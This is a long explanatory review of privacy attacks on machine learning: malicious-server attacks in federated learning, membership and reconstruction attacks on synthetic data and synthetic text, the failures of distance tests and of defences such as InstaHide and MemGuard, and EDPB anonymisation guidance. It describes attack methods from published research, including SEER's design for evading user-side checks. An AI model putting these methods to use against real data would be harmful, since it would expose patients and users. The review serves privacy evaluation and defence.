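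Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, used fake participants to defeat secure aggregation combined with noise added by each user. The server usually decides who takes part in each round, so it can pick one real user and fill the other places with devices it controls. These devices send zeros and add no noise, so the sum is the real user's update with only that user's share of the noise. If a round has 100 places and each user adds a hundredth of the intended variance, the noise protecting the real user has a tenth of the intended standard deviation. The server also sends trap weights that make the user's data easier to recover from the update.

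The protection varied even among one user's examples. The usual rule limits the size of the whole gradient, but the attack uses the gradients at individual neurons. An example that produces a large gradient at one neuron and small gradients elsewhere can stay under the limit, and its signal then stands out from the noise.

This attack breaks the aggregation proof's assumption that enough participants are honest. Model inconsistency, by contrast, needs no fake users. The directory of keys is supposed to exclude fake users, but it can do so only if someone other than the server's operator vouches for the devices. Google researchers once added 189 fake devices to Gboard's federated system for a study, and the devices trained alongside real users. Boenisch and colleagues take this as evidence that an operator could do the same in an attack. They conclude that people should take part only if they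 trust the server or add enough noise on their own devices, and acknowledge that the noise makes the model worse.

### The case that users would notice

The main objection to all this work is that the tampering is easy to notice. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that these attacks cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect. For example, when a server adds a layer, standard software either reports an error because the weights don't match the user's copy of the model, or ignores the extra layer. This objection is strong if the server can send only weights, but weaker if the server also supplies the training program, as in the typical round described by Avent and colleagues.

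A server can avoid adding a layer by turning the existing convolutions into filters that pass the image through unchanged. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) reports that this alters about 98% of the weights in a ResNet-18, and that a user could detect it by looking for filters with a single non-zero entry.

Other attacks leave traces in the gradients. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, changed only the weights, so that one example dominates the update. Garov and colleagues proposed that each user check for this before sending anything. For each layer, the user compares the size of the largest example's gradient with the combined size of the others:

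ratio = largest / (total − largest)

In an ordinary batch of four, the sizes might all be 1, giving a ratio of 1/3. If one example has size 30 and the rest have size 1, the ratio is 10. An overfitted model sometimes produces a high ratio even when the server is honest. Garov and colleagues think the user should withhold the update in that case too, because it would still expose someone's data.

They ran several attacks on 100 batches of 128 images. The strongest setting of Wen's attack recovered an image from 77 batches, but went undetected in only 4 of those. LOKI recovered an image from every batch, but the checks detected it every time. Weaker settings of Wen's attack were harder to detect but failed more often, which is consistent with the objection.

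### An attack built to pass the checks

Garov and colleagues then designed an attack of their own, called SEER, to avoid these traces. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder. The first part of the decoder, d, multiplies the update by a secret matrix. Training adjusts the matrix and the model so that the gradient of every image comes out close to zero except for one, such as the brightest in the batch. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term separately, so the decoder works on the combined gradient of all B images:

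d(g₁ + … + g_B) = d(g₁) + … + d(g_B) ≈ d(g_target)

The second part of the decoder turns the result back into an image. A user who examines the gradients sees nothing unusual, because one image stands out only after the gradients are multiplied by a matrix the user doesn't have. The weights also look natural because they come from ordinary training.

In the same comparison, SEER recovered an image from 90 of the 100 batches, and the checks flagged none of them. Under secure aggregation with four or eight users, it succeeded on 41% to 53% of the combined batches. The attack can work even when the server's training data differ from the victim's. A decoder trained on images of everyday objects recovered 98% of its targets from batches of skin-lesion photographs sent by a single user. Preparing the attack took less than seven days on one graphics processor for small images and fourteen for larger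 ones. Garov and colleagues saw no clear way to detect it.

Wang and Li replied that SEER depends on two conditions that are becoming rare. The first is batch normalisation, which uses statistics of the whole batch. This lets the server single out the brightest image in each batch, instead of relying on exactly one image to exceed a fixed cutoff. Many newer networks normalise each image separately, and federated learning often avoids batch normalisation because it can reduce accuracy when users' data differ. The second condition is that users take only one training step. Further steps overwrite the server's changes to the weights, and the attack weakens considerably after as few as five.

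The point about training steps is stronger. Wang and Li say that replacing batch normalisation makes SEER ineffective, but by their own calculation it lowers the maximum chance of singling out an image from above 90% to about 37%. A server that could steal a photograph in a third of its attempts would still be dangerous.

Wang and Li also built a detector. Before the real training, the user takes five practice steps on 128 examples and watches for abnormal jumps in statistics of the weights and activations. For an honest ResNet-18, the largest score stayed below 4,000, while under Wen's attack it reached nearly 100 billion after one step. This is convincing evidence that the detector catches Wen's attack, but other checks already catch that attack easily. Wang and Li expected the detector to catch SEER through abnormal activations, but the detection results they report are for Wen's attack.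 The practice steps took less than a second on a desktop with a powerful graphics card, and would probably take longer on a phone.

Newer attacks assume that such checks are in place. *MAUI* (2025) considers a server that must get past an anomaly detector and sees only the gradients of the model's final part. In *ARES* (2026), the server may change the weights but not the architecture. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) applies hidden weight changes to language model fine-tuning, partly to bypass secure aggregation. The claim that effective attacks are always detectable therefore describes the attacks examined so far and has not been proven for future ones.

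Researchers also disagree about whether to expect a malicious server. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, argue that assuming a fully compromised server is often too strong, because companies keep servers in controlled environments. They consider dishonest participants a more practical threat. But an attacker may not need control for long. *ARES* mentions a temporary breach, and Boenisch and colleagues suggest that two or three colluding employees could be enough to approve a change to the code. Fowl and colleagues point to services that let outside companies train their own models on users' devices, where the attacker could be a customer.

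Secure aggregation provides real protection against an honest-but-curious server. Garov and colleagues accept that it is effective against attacks that don't tamper with the model. Users also don't have to trust the operator to delete their individual updates, though they still have to trust it to send out a model it hasn't tampered with.

### Checking that everyone has the same model

Some of the attacks fail if all users receive the same model. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that users check this by comparing short fingerprints, or hashes, of the models they received. The server relays the users' messages and could alter them, so each user must sign the fingerprint and know the others' public keys in advance. This can add a round of communication, which is a serious drawback when phones may disconnect at any moment.

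Their other proposal needs no extra round. Each user computes the mask for a pair from the pair's shared secret and the model that user received, so the masks cancel if both users received the same model. Suppose that Ana and Ben receive the silencing model, which changes the Ana–Ben mask to 12, Ana's mask for Cleo to 9 and Ben's mask for Cleo to 8. Cleo receives the normal model and still uses 4 and 6. Ana sends 0 + 12 + 9 = 21, Ben sends 0 − 12 + 8 = −4 and Cleo sends 7 − 4 − 6 = −3. The server gets 14 instead of Cleo's 7, and cannot correct the error without knowing the masks.

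Tying the cryptography to the model that produced the inputs stops gradient suppression and LOKI, because both need to send different models to different users. It does not stop a server that sends the same malicious model to everyone, as in *Robbing the Fed* and SEER. It also does not protect a user grouped only with fake devices, because there is no other honest user to compare with.

Another option is to split the server's role between several organisations. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers hold overlapping shares of the updates. Each computes the new model and a hash of it, and they abort if the hashes differ, so the others will catch one server that tampers with the result. This check protects the correctness of the new model, but users still have to trust that the servers will not collude.

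### Who could check in a real deployment

The victim of an attack may be the user least able to notice it. In gradient suppression, Ana and Ben can see that their gradients are zero, but Cleo, the victim, receives an honest model. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that users who compute a zero gradient should leave the round, which would leave too few participants for the server to unmask Cleo's update. Cleo's privacy would then depend on software on other users' phones. This check would also miss the attack that zeroes the gradients of only two parameters, because honest training also gives many parameters zero gradients.

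On a consumer phone, an app does the training, and the company that runs the server often writes the app. Few people could inspect the millions of weights the server sends. A check on them inside the app would help against an intruder on the server or an outside customer who supplies a model, but it offers little protection against the company itself, which could remove the check in the next update. *All You Need Is Matplotlib* (2022), a CleverHans blog post on the trap-weights attack, similarly concludes that federated learning with aggregation and noise can offer some privacy if the user trusts the server enough.

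Hospitals are in a better position because a small group of them can agree on the architecture in advance, verify each other's keys directly and have their own engineers inspect each model before training on it. They could also require several local steps and refuse models that use batch normalisation, to remove the conditions that SEER relies on. But aggregation benefits a small group less, and it would not have protected the two Swedish hospitals from each other.

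## Is synthetic data anonymous?

A hospital can also avoid sharing its records by publishing synthetic data. It fits a generative model, or generator, to its patients' records and releases only artificial records drawn from it. No released row belongs to a real patient, so there seems to be nobody to identify. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) quotes the European Commission's research centre as arguing that synthesis makes attacks "virtually impossible" because the original records "are simply no longer there". The paper adds that vendors often claim to meet the anonymisation standard of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

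The conclusion doesn't follow, because the generator is a function of the real records. A simple generator counts how often each value occurs in each column, then fills every column of a new row independently at those frequencies. Suppose the data cover 1,000 people from one town, and only one of them was born in the Netherlands. Each synthetic row has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a Dutch birthplace, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 rows shows it is:

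1 − (1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The row with the Dutch birthplace is fictional, with an age and an income drawn from other people. But that birthplace can appear only if the town's one Dutch resident was in the data, so anyone who knows there is only one learns that this person's record was used. A larger dataset doesn't help, because with a million people and a million synthetic rows, the chance that such a row appears is still about 63%.

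### Outliers in hospital records

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, measured how much protection synthetic data give to individual people. They used two tables, a sample of the 1994 US census called Adult and a set of hospital records from Texas, and five generators:

- **IndHist** counts values column by column, as in the example above.
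- **BayNet** also models how each column depends on a few others.
- **CTGAN** trains two neural networks against each other, one producing rows and the other trying to tell them from real ones.
- **PrivBay** is a differentially private version of BayNet.
- **PATEGAN** trains a pair of competing networks with differential privacy.

The first attack was membership inference. The attacker names a target, and a coin toss decides whether the target's record or somebody else's completes a dataset of 1,000 records. A generator trained on that dataset then produces 1,000 synthetic rows. The attacker sees only those rows and guesses whether the target was in the data. To prepare, the attacker takes 10,000 similar records and trains the same kind of generator on samples with and without the target. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of synthetic dataset using summary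 statistics, counts of each value, or correlations between columns.

Stadler and colleagues scored the result as follows:

advantage = P(guess "in" | target in) − P(guess "in" | target out)

privacy gain = 1 − advantage

If the attacker guesses "in" for 90% of the datasets that used the target's record and 20% of those that didn't, the advantage is 0.7 and the privacy gain is 0.3. If the hospital published the real records, the attacker could look for the target in them, and the gain would be zero.

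The three generators without differential privacy gave almost perfect protection to records chosen at random. The researchers also picked five outliers from each table, people with rare or extreme values such as very high hospital charges. Four of the five hospital outliers had an average privacy gain below 0.8 against an attack based on summary statistics. For one target, CTGAN's gain was below 0.005, so the synthetic data protected that person no better than the real records would have.

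Nobody could have predicted which outliers would be exposed. Against the same attack, three hospital outliers had gains below 0.3 with CTGAN but up to 0.77 with IndHist. On the census data, IndHist's lowest gain was 0.64 when the attacker used summary statistics, but below 0.32 when the attacker used correlations. The most exposed person also changed. The drop is surprising because IndHist fills each column independently and is not designed to preserve correlations. To predict the protection, a data holder would have to know which features an attacker will use and which of them the generator happens to preserve.

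In the second attack, attribute inference, the attacker knows everything about the target except one value and trains a model on the published data to predict it. The attacker gains an advantage only if the prediction is better when the target's record was used to produce that data. Synthetic data hid the outliers' length of hospital stay almost perfectly. It brought little improvement for race, mainly because even the real data had given the attacker little advantage.

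Stadler and colleagues compared synthetic data with an older method, an NHS England procedure that groups values, deletes rare rows, caps extreme numbers and enforces k-anonymity. The procedure protected the two hospital outliers whose records it was likely to delete, but left the other three with a privacy gain of 0.3 or less against at least one attack. Synthetic data from BayNet raised the gain for those three to at least 0.48 against the attack based on summary statistics. Against the correlation-based attack, however, another outlier's gain fell from 1.0 with the NHS procedure to 0.62 with BayNet.

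The synthetic data were also less useful than real records. A model that predicts a patient's risk of dying on a five-level scale was right 72.2% of the time after training on 1,000 real records. Its accuracy was 70.5% after training on the NHS version, 68.0% on BayNet's data, and 62.0% on PrivBay's data, even at a weak privacy setting. With 5,000 records, accuracy was nearly the same on PrivBay's data (68.4%) as on BayNet's (68.9%).

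These experiments refute the claim that synthetic data protect everyone, but they don't show what share of people a typical release exposes, because they tested a few targets in small datasets and gave the attacker plenty of similar data.

### Private generators that leaked

PrivBay and PATEGAN, which use differential privacy, should have protected the outliers too. Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε mean stronger protection, and Stadler and colleagues set it to 0.1. At that value, a theorem limits the attacker's advantage to e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105. Every target's gain should therefore have been at least 0.89, but two of the five hospital outliers had gains below 0.1.

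A bound that holds for any attacker can fail this badly only if the software breaks the bound's assumptions. Both generators need to know the range of each numerical column and the possible values of each categorical one. The published code read these from the private data. If one patient's bill of $2 million is the highest in the data and the next highest is $500,000, the generator allows bills up to $2 million only when that patient is present. The noise the algorithm adds later does not hide the range, so a synthetic bill of $1.5 million reveals that the patient is in the data.

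The researchers rewrote both programs to take ranges and categories as separate inputs, and most outliers then received the promised protection. A few still did not, perhaps because of other flaws in the code or because the new ranges were related to the private data.

The repair made the synthetic data much less accurate. For the hospital data, the researchers took the ranges from a different year's records, so they no longer fitted closely. The error in one average charge rose from 34,000 to 621,000 for PrivBay at ε = 10. It rose from 9,000 to 215,000 for BayNet, which has no differential privacy, so much of the damage came from the poorly fitting ranges rather than the noise. A hospital with good public information about its columns would lose less accuracy, but one with a rare and valuable dataset may have no such information.

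### Distance to closest record

Most organisations don't attack their synthetic data before release. They use a cheaper test called distance to closest record, or DCR. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, half of the leading vendors rely only on this and similar measures. For each synthetic row s, the test finds the nearest record r in the training data:

DCR(s) = minimum over r of distance(s, r)

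The test measures the distance from each synthetic row to its nearest training record, then does the same for a holdout set of real records that the generator never saw. Under the usual rule, the synthetic data pass if the fifth percentile of their distances is at least as large as the holdout's. The reasoning is that synthetic rows should be no closer to the training data than other real people are. Vendors often add a count of exact copies and a test that divides the distance to the nearest record by the distance to the second nearest.

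A percentile can hide a small number of badly exposed people. Suppose a hospital releases 1,000 synthetic rows, and the holdout's fifth percentile is 0.50. The fifth percentile of the synthetic rows is the 50th-smallest distance, which is 0.60. Now replace ten ordinary rows with near-copies of ten unusual patients, each at a distance of 0.01. The near-copies become the ten smallest distances, so the row that was 40th moves to 50th. If its distance is 0.56, the data still pass comfortably. The median changes proportionally less, because the 490th-smallest distance becomes the 500th. Counting exact copies also finds nothing, since each near-copy differs slightly from the original, even though the release discloses almost everything in those ten patients' records.

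Ganev and De Cristofaro give a more extreme example, a "synthetic" dataset that exactly copies the holdout set. It passes all three tests because its distances to the training data are the same as the holdout's, but releasing it would publish the records of every real person in the holdout.

### Attacks on data that passed

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) applied these tests and membership attacks to the same synthetic data. They used IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN to generate more than 10,000 datasets from three tables, two from censuses and one from a bank's marketing campaign. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and table, every dataset passed all three tests. The highest failure rate was 12%, for BayNet on the UK census.

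They then attacked 100 outliers in each combination. They report the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen dataset generated with the target than to one generated without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Among datasets that had passed, the AUC exceeded 0.8 for some targets, and in most combinations it reached 0.6 for a sizeable fraction of targets. For BayNet on the UK census, excluding the datasets that had failed made no difference to how well the attack worked.

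The risk extended beyond the chosen outliers. When Yao and colleagues ran the attack on all 1,000 people in one training set, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because every dataset still passed when they tried every percentile from zero to ten on these data.

The most exposed person in the study is the one record in the Adult table with "Holland-Netherlands" as its country of birth. CTGAN produced that value in 92% of the datasets it generated after training on this record, and never when trained without it. Measuring the distance between rows can miss this leak because the distance adds up differences over all the columns, so a match in one column hardly affects it. The synthetic rows with that country weren't the closest ones to the real record.

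Yao and colleagues also tested two diffusion models, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, which learn to turn random noise into records step by step. They used attacks from a contest described in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026), the first to target diffusion models for complex tables. They trained ten models of each type, and all 20 synthetic datasets passed the DCR test. They then attacked 200 people from each training set and 200 outsiders, with the threshold set high enough that the attack misidentified no outsider as a member. An attacker without access to the model's internals still identified more than 5% of the members for most datasets, and more than 10%, or 20 people, for some. With full access to the model, the attack identified more than 20% of the members in all ten TabDDPM datasets.

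Average distance was no better for ranking datasets by risk. The clearest relationship Yao and colleagues found was a correlation of 0.47 in the wrong direction, with attacks more successful on datasets where the distances were larger. Ten datasets are too few to conclude much from this, but it does not support using distance as a measure of privacy.

### Synthetic text

Organisations can also generate artificial text, such as customer messages or medical notes, by training a language model on real text and then prompting it. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who sees only the generated text. They trained the Mistral-7B model on film reviews, news articles or pairs of sentences, and had it generate a dataset about as large as the original.

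The researchers measured leakage with canaries, which are records deliberately inserted in the training data. They wrote 1,000 and inserted about half of them, 12 times each. The attack counts which word follows which in the synthetic text and calculates each canary's probability from those counts. It then divides this by the average probability from four comparison models, because some sentences are probable anyway. The best AUC was 0.74 for film reviews, 0.68 for news and 0.77 for sentence pairs. Attackers who could query the model itself did much better, with AUCs from 0.89 to above 0.99.

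The attack detected canaries from small shifts in the frequency of word pairs and didn't depend on copied passages. In a later experiment with film reviews, an average of 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences appeared somewhere in the synthetic text if the model had trained on it, compared with 4.1 if it hadn't. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared in either case, so a search for copied sentences would have found very little.

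Testers usually make canaries as strange as possible, for example from random words, because models memorise surprising text well. Anyone who can query the model can then check whether it assigns the canary an unusually high probability. But a model prompted for a film review produces text that resembles a film review, so the random words never appear in the output. Meeus and colleagues found that stranger canaries made the attack on the model stronger but the attack on the synthetic text weaker, until the latter was no better than guessing. An auditor who used standard canaries and looked only at the synthetic text could wrongly conclude that nothing leaks.

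Their solution was a canary that begins like an ordinary review and ends strangely. The opening resembles text the model is likely to write, and the strange ending makes the model more likely to memorize the canary. When the first 30 of 50 words were ordinary, the AUC for film reviews was 0.760, compared with 0.673 with no ordinary opening and 0.741 for a completely ordinary canary. The improvement is modest. Each canary also appeared 16 times in the training data, so a sentence that occurs once is probably much safer.

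### Newer attacks on tables

Language models can generate tables too, by writing each row as a string of characters. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models tend to copy runs of digits. Suppose a real income is 48213.77 and a synthetic one is 18213.77. A distance test treats them as far apart because they differ by 30,000, but only one character has changed. The researchers' attack counts the single-character edits between a real record and the nearest synthetic row. In one experiment, a model called TabPFN-v2 received 128 real rows as examples, and the attack separated them perfectly from other real rows, while attacks based on numerical distance largely missed the leak. GPT-4o-mini leaked relatively little in the same series of experiments, so the danger depends heavily on the model.

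Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), whose attacks won a 2025 competition run by the US standards institute NIST, made the broadest comparison so far in *Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*. They ran 14 attacks against 13 ways of producing a dataset for release. The attacker knows a few facts about a person, such as age and sex, and uses the release to infer the rest. The choice of release method affected the risk far more than the choice of attack. Two older techniques, which delete some values or swap them between records, produced the most exposed releases. Among the synthetic data generators, only the diffusion model produced releases that were nearly as exposed.

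An attacker can guess something correctly about a person whose data hasn't leaked. If a release shows that most retired farmers in a region have high blood pressure, an attacker can guess the same about a retired farmer there who was never in the data. Golob and colleagues therefore ran each attack on people in the training data and on others from the same population. Most of the attackers' success came from general patterns that applied equally to both groups. But two releases that allowed equally accurate guesses about outsiders could differ eightfold in how much memorised information about members they contained. The risk from the diffusion model fell mainly on people with unusual records, much as in the Stadler experiments.

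Testing one table at a time can also miss leaks when a synthetic database has several linked tables, such as a bank's customers, accounts and payments. In the dissertation *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, Ward (2026) combined each customer's rows across tables and found that attacks on single tables systematically underestimate the leakage. The generators that imitated the real database best leaked substantially, while one that imitated it poorly leaked less.

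### The European test of anonymity

In Europe, the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so synthetic data are exempt if they are anonymous. In 2014 a group of European regulators named three risks that anonymisation has to deal with: singling out (isolating one person in the data), linkability (connecting records about the same person), and inference (deducing something about a person from other information).

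The group's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), applied the idea of anonymity to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, the EDPB asks assessors to consider direct access to the model and to use state-of-the-art attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction. They criticise the opinion for not explaining how those attacks relate to the three risks or how much knowledge assessors should assume the attacker has.

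The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published as a draft in July 2026, give more detail. The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The final version will replace the 2014 opinion. The draft turns the three risks into criteria called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three count as anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis.

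For synthetic data, the third criterion matters most. An inference violates it if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and relies on the released data rather than general knowledge. To check the last condition, the EDPB suggests comparing A(D) with A(D′), where D is the original data, D′ is the same data without John Smith, and A is the anonymisation process. An inference about Smith that works equally well from both comes from the population at large, while one that works only from A(D) comes from Smith's own record. Stadler and colleagues used essentially the same comparison to define an attacker's advantage. The EDPB also counts revealing membership as a possible violation, as when a dataset shows that someone belongs to a club.

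The draft requires protection for every person in the dataset. If the risk is more than insignificant for some people, the holder must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles their records separately from the rest. In the example with ten near-copies among 1,000 rows, the release would not be anonymous even if the other 990 rows were safe. A percentile-based test can't establish that every person is protected.

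But not every successful attack in a research paper would matter legally. The EDPB describes an attacker who correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of many guesses is right, and concludes that this is not a violation. An attack with an AUC of 0.6 may therefore have no legal significance, since its signal is so weak that the attacker could rarely be confident about anyone. The diffusion-model attacks that identified members of the training set with no false positives are much more serious.

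Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. A hospital that gives synthetic data to one research institute can take into account that institute's means of identifying patients. If it publishes the data online, it has to consider everyone, including relatives who already know most of a patient's record. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to attack, and expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper.

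### Assessing the model as well as the rows

Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that a privacy assessment should cover the generator as well as the rows it has produced. Until about 2022, companies typically generated one dataset and discarded the generator. Many products now let customers query the generator, create as many datasets as they like, and request rows of a particular kind. One dataset may contain no rows resembling an unusual patient, but a customer who requests a thousand rows about patients over 95 from the same generator may receive several that resemble her.

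Some researchers match each legal risk with a type of attack. To test for singling out, testers would probe the model for outputs that depend on one person. They would use membership inference to test for linkability, attribute inference to test for inference, and full reconstruction to test for all three together. The researchers acknowledge that the matches are incomplete, and they do not say how successful an attack must be before data stop being anonymous. Membership inference is an especially loose match for linkability, because learning that someone is in a dataset doesn't connect the person to any particular row.

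In experiments on both text and diffusion models, attackers with access to the model did much better than those who saw only its output. This supports testing the generator itself, not just a sample of its output. The argument is weaker when a data holder publishes one dataset and deletes the generator, because nobody can then query the model. Even then, testing the generator before deleting it gives better evidence than testing one sample, which may look safe by luck.

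Repeated distance tests can also leak information about the real records. The software computes the scores from those records, and vendors often show customers the scores for each new dataset. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite their earlier work, in which an attacker reconstructed training records by querying the generator and the scores.

### Where synthetic data can be safe enough

For most people in most releases, the measured risk is low. The random targets in the Stadler experiments were almost perfectly protected. Ward's dissertation tested attackers who see the released data but know nothing about the generator, in 1,525 runs across 35 datasets and nine types of generator. Even in the 100 runs where the best attack was most successful, its median AUC was only 0.594. An average over many people is weak evidence about the risk to the most exposed, but these results suggest that a casual attacker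 would usually learn little.

That may be enough when the records are not very sensitive, the recipients are few and known, and the alternative is to share the real data. A university could give students synthetic records for writing and testing code, then run the finished code on the real records itself. The university should still remove rare categories and extreme values first, and should not call the synthetic records anonymous just because a computer generated them.

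Generators with differential privacy are the better-supported choice for sensitive data or public release. Meeus and colleagues trained their language model this way with ε = 8, and the AUCs of their attack fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The text remained useful, since a classifier trained on the private synthetic reviews was 91.6% accurate, compared with 91.5% for ordinary synthetic reviews and 92.3% for real ones. However, they tested the attack on this model with the older, strange canaries, not the improved ones, and for sentence pairs the attack had been close to guessing even without differential privacy.

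Golob and colleagues tested six private generators and found that below an ε of about 10, lowering ε steadily reduced reconstruction. Above that, raising ε a hundredfold changed the reconstruction score by at most 3.5 points out of 100, because these generators are too simple to reproduce much detail about individuals anyway. The results are specific to the generators and attacks tested, and a more detailed generator with the same ε could leak more.

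With differential privacy, a synthetic row can match a real person's record exactly without revealing that person, because the same row could have appeared if the person had been absent from the data. Conversely, the row that revealed the Dutch-born person had little in common with the real record except the country. Resemblance to a real record is therefore the wrong thing to measure.

A generator that hides whether any one person was in the data can't preserve a pattern that only that person's record contains. This limits the use of private synthetic data for studying fraud and rare medical conditions, where the unusual records are the interesting ones, although vendors have recommended synthetic data for both. Researchers who need such patterns will need controlled access to the real records.

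## Why did privacy defences without a proof pass their own tests?

Vendors who rely on distance tests never attack their synthetic data. Other designers attacked their own defences before publishing and reported that the attacks failed, but later researchers broke many of these defences. The designers had often tested with attacks that didn't take account of how the defence worked, and their scores averaged the risk over thousands of people, so a few badly exposed people hardly affected the result. Designers also compared their methods with differentially private models that were less accurate than they could have been.

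### How InstaHide disguised images

InstaHide disguises images so that their owner can let others train a model on them. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, presented it as a light form of encryption, and it won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize. In the strongest version, a hospital encodes a private scan in three steps:

1. It picks a second private scan and four public images, for example from ImageNet.
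2. It blends the six images using random weights that add up to 1.
3. It flips the sign of each pixel value in the blend at random.

As a formula, with private images x, public images p and weights λ:

encoded image = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + λ₄p₂ + λ₅p₃ + λ₆p₄)

Here σ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The hospital blends the labels of the two private images with the same weights, so a label might be "0.3 tumour, 0.2 healthy". It re-encodes every scan with new random choices for each pass through the training data.

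Models could still learn from the result. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, models trained with the strongest version reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 95% for ordinary training and 72% for a differentially private model.

Huang and colleagues knew that blending alone was weak, because an attacker can compare the blend with each public image and subtract the ones that match. They added sign flips to prevent that comparison, so that an attacker would have to try every combination of public images, about 10¹⁴ for two images from a collection of ten million. A theoretical argument suggested that no shortcut exists for arbitrary lists of numbers, though Huang and colleagues acknowledged that real images are not arbitrary. They tried several attacks without much success, then published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images as a challenge.

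### How the attack recovered the originals

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images in under an hour of computing. Their attack does not search through public images.

The attack first removes the signs of the pixel values. If a blended pixel is −0.3, the encoding contains either −0.3 or 0.3, and the attacker uses 0.3 in either case. Huang and colleagues had pointed out in a footnote that flipping signs at random is equivalent to publishing the absolute values.

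Next, the attack finds encodings that share a private image. Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network to detect whether two encodings did so, using encodings they had made themselves, and it was correct for 91% of pairs. They used its outputs to sort the challenge's encodings into 100 overlapping groups, one for each private image. Huang and colleagues had conjectured that this sorting would be hard, partly because encodings of different images looked statistically alike.

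In the last step, the attacker reads the weights of the private images from the blended labels and uses algebra to solve for their pixels. Suppose a pixel is 0.6 in scan A and 0.5 in scan B. The two scans contribute 0.34 to that pixel in an encoding with 0.4 of A and 0.2 of B, and 0.32 in one with 0.2 of A and 0.4 of B. Those two sums are enough to solve for both values. The public images add noise to each equation, and the missing signs complicate the solution, but the challenge supplied 5,000 equations for the 100 unknown values at each pixel, so the noise largely averaged out.

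Carlini and colleagues found that blending in more public images, which was meant to increase security, made their attack stronger. The attack treats the sum of those images as random noise, and the sum looks more like noise when it includes many unrelated images.

Huang and colleagues replied that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, and that in federated learning an attacker sees gradients, not the encoded images. The first point does limit this attack. The second is weaker, because they had also proposed sending encoded images directly to a server, and had argued that the method was secure even against an attacker who held every encoding.

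Carlini and colleagues also built a faster attack that needs only one encoding of each image, provided the attacker has the public collection. It begins with a neural network that guesses the missing signs. Huang and colleagues had tested the same idea and found the guesses too poor to use. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different blends, but they show that one failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack can't work.

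In 2021, MIT researchers proposed NeuraCrypt, which encoded medical images with a secret neural network whose weights were random. Later that year, several of the researchers who had broken InstaHide completely solved NeuraCrypt's public challenge.

Carlini and colleagues also proved that no encoding can support accurate training and still make any two datasets indistinguishable to an attacker. The theorem doesn't rule out an encoding that meets the weaker goal of preventing reconstruction, but InstaHide didn't meet that goal either.

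### Defences tuned to one attack

A defence can also pass because its designers built it to defeat the attack they later tested it with. MemGuard, a defence against membership inference, adds noise to a model's predictions until an attack classifier gives even odds that a record was in the training data. Adversarial regularisation trains the model to fool such a classifier. Their designers reported attack accuracies of 50% to 52% for both defences, where guessing gives 50%.

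Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, replaced the attack's classifier with simpler rules, such as checking whether the model's confidence in the right answer exceeds a threshold set separately for each class. The attack's accuracy against MemGuard rose from 50.1% to 69.1% on location data and from 50.3% to 74.2% on hospital records. Against adversarial regularisation, it rose to about 59% on both datasets. That defence did no better than stopping training early, a routine way to keep a model from memorising its data.

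The same problem had already appeared in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the model's gradients, and some defences made the gradients useless without making the model more robust. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. Designers then began to report adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined, most of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. Designers who test their own defence may try one way of adapting the attack and miss another that would succeed.

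### What an average hides

Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, half of whom were in the training data. The attack identifies ten members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its expected accuracy is:

(10 + 9,990 × 0.5) / 10,000 = 50.05%

This looks like guessing, yet ten people have no protection at all.

Many researchers now report a stricter measure, the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. It is the share of members that the attack identifies when it may wrongly flag only a small share of non-members, such as 0.1%. In the example, that limit is five non-members. Random guesses that flag five non-members will also flag about five members, so together with the ten exposed members the attack finds about 15 of the 5,000, or 0.3%. The score still depends on how many other people are in the data. With 100,000 people on the list and the same ten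 exposed, it falls to about 0.12%.

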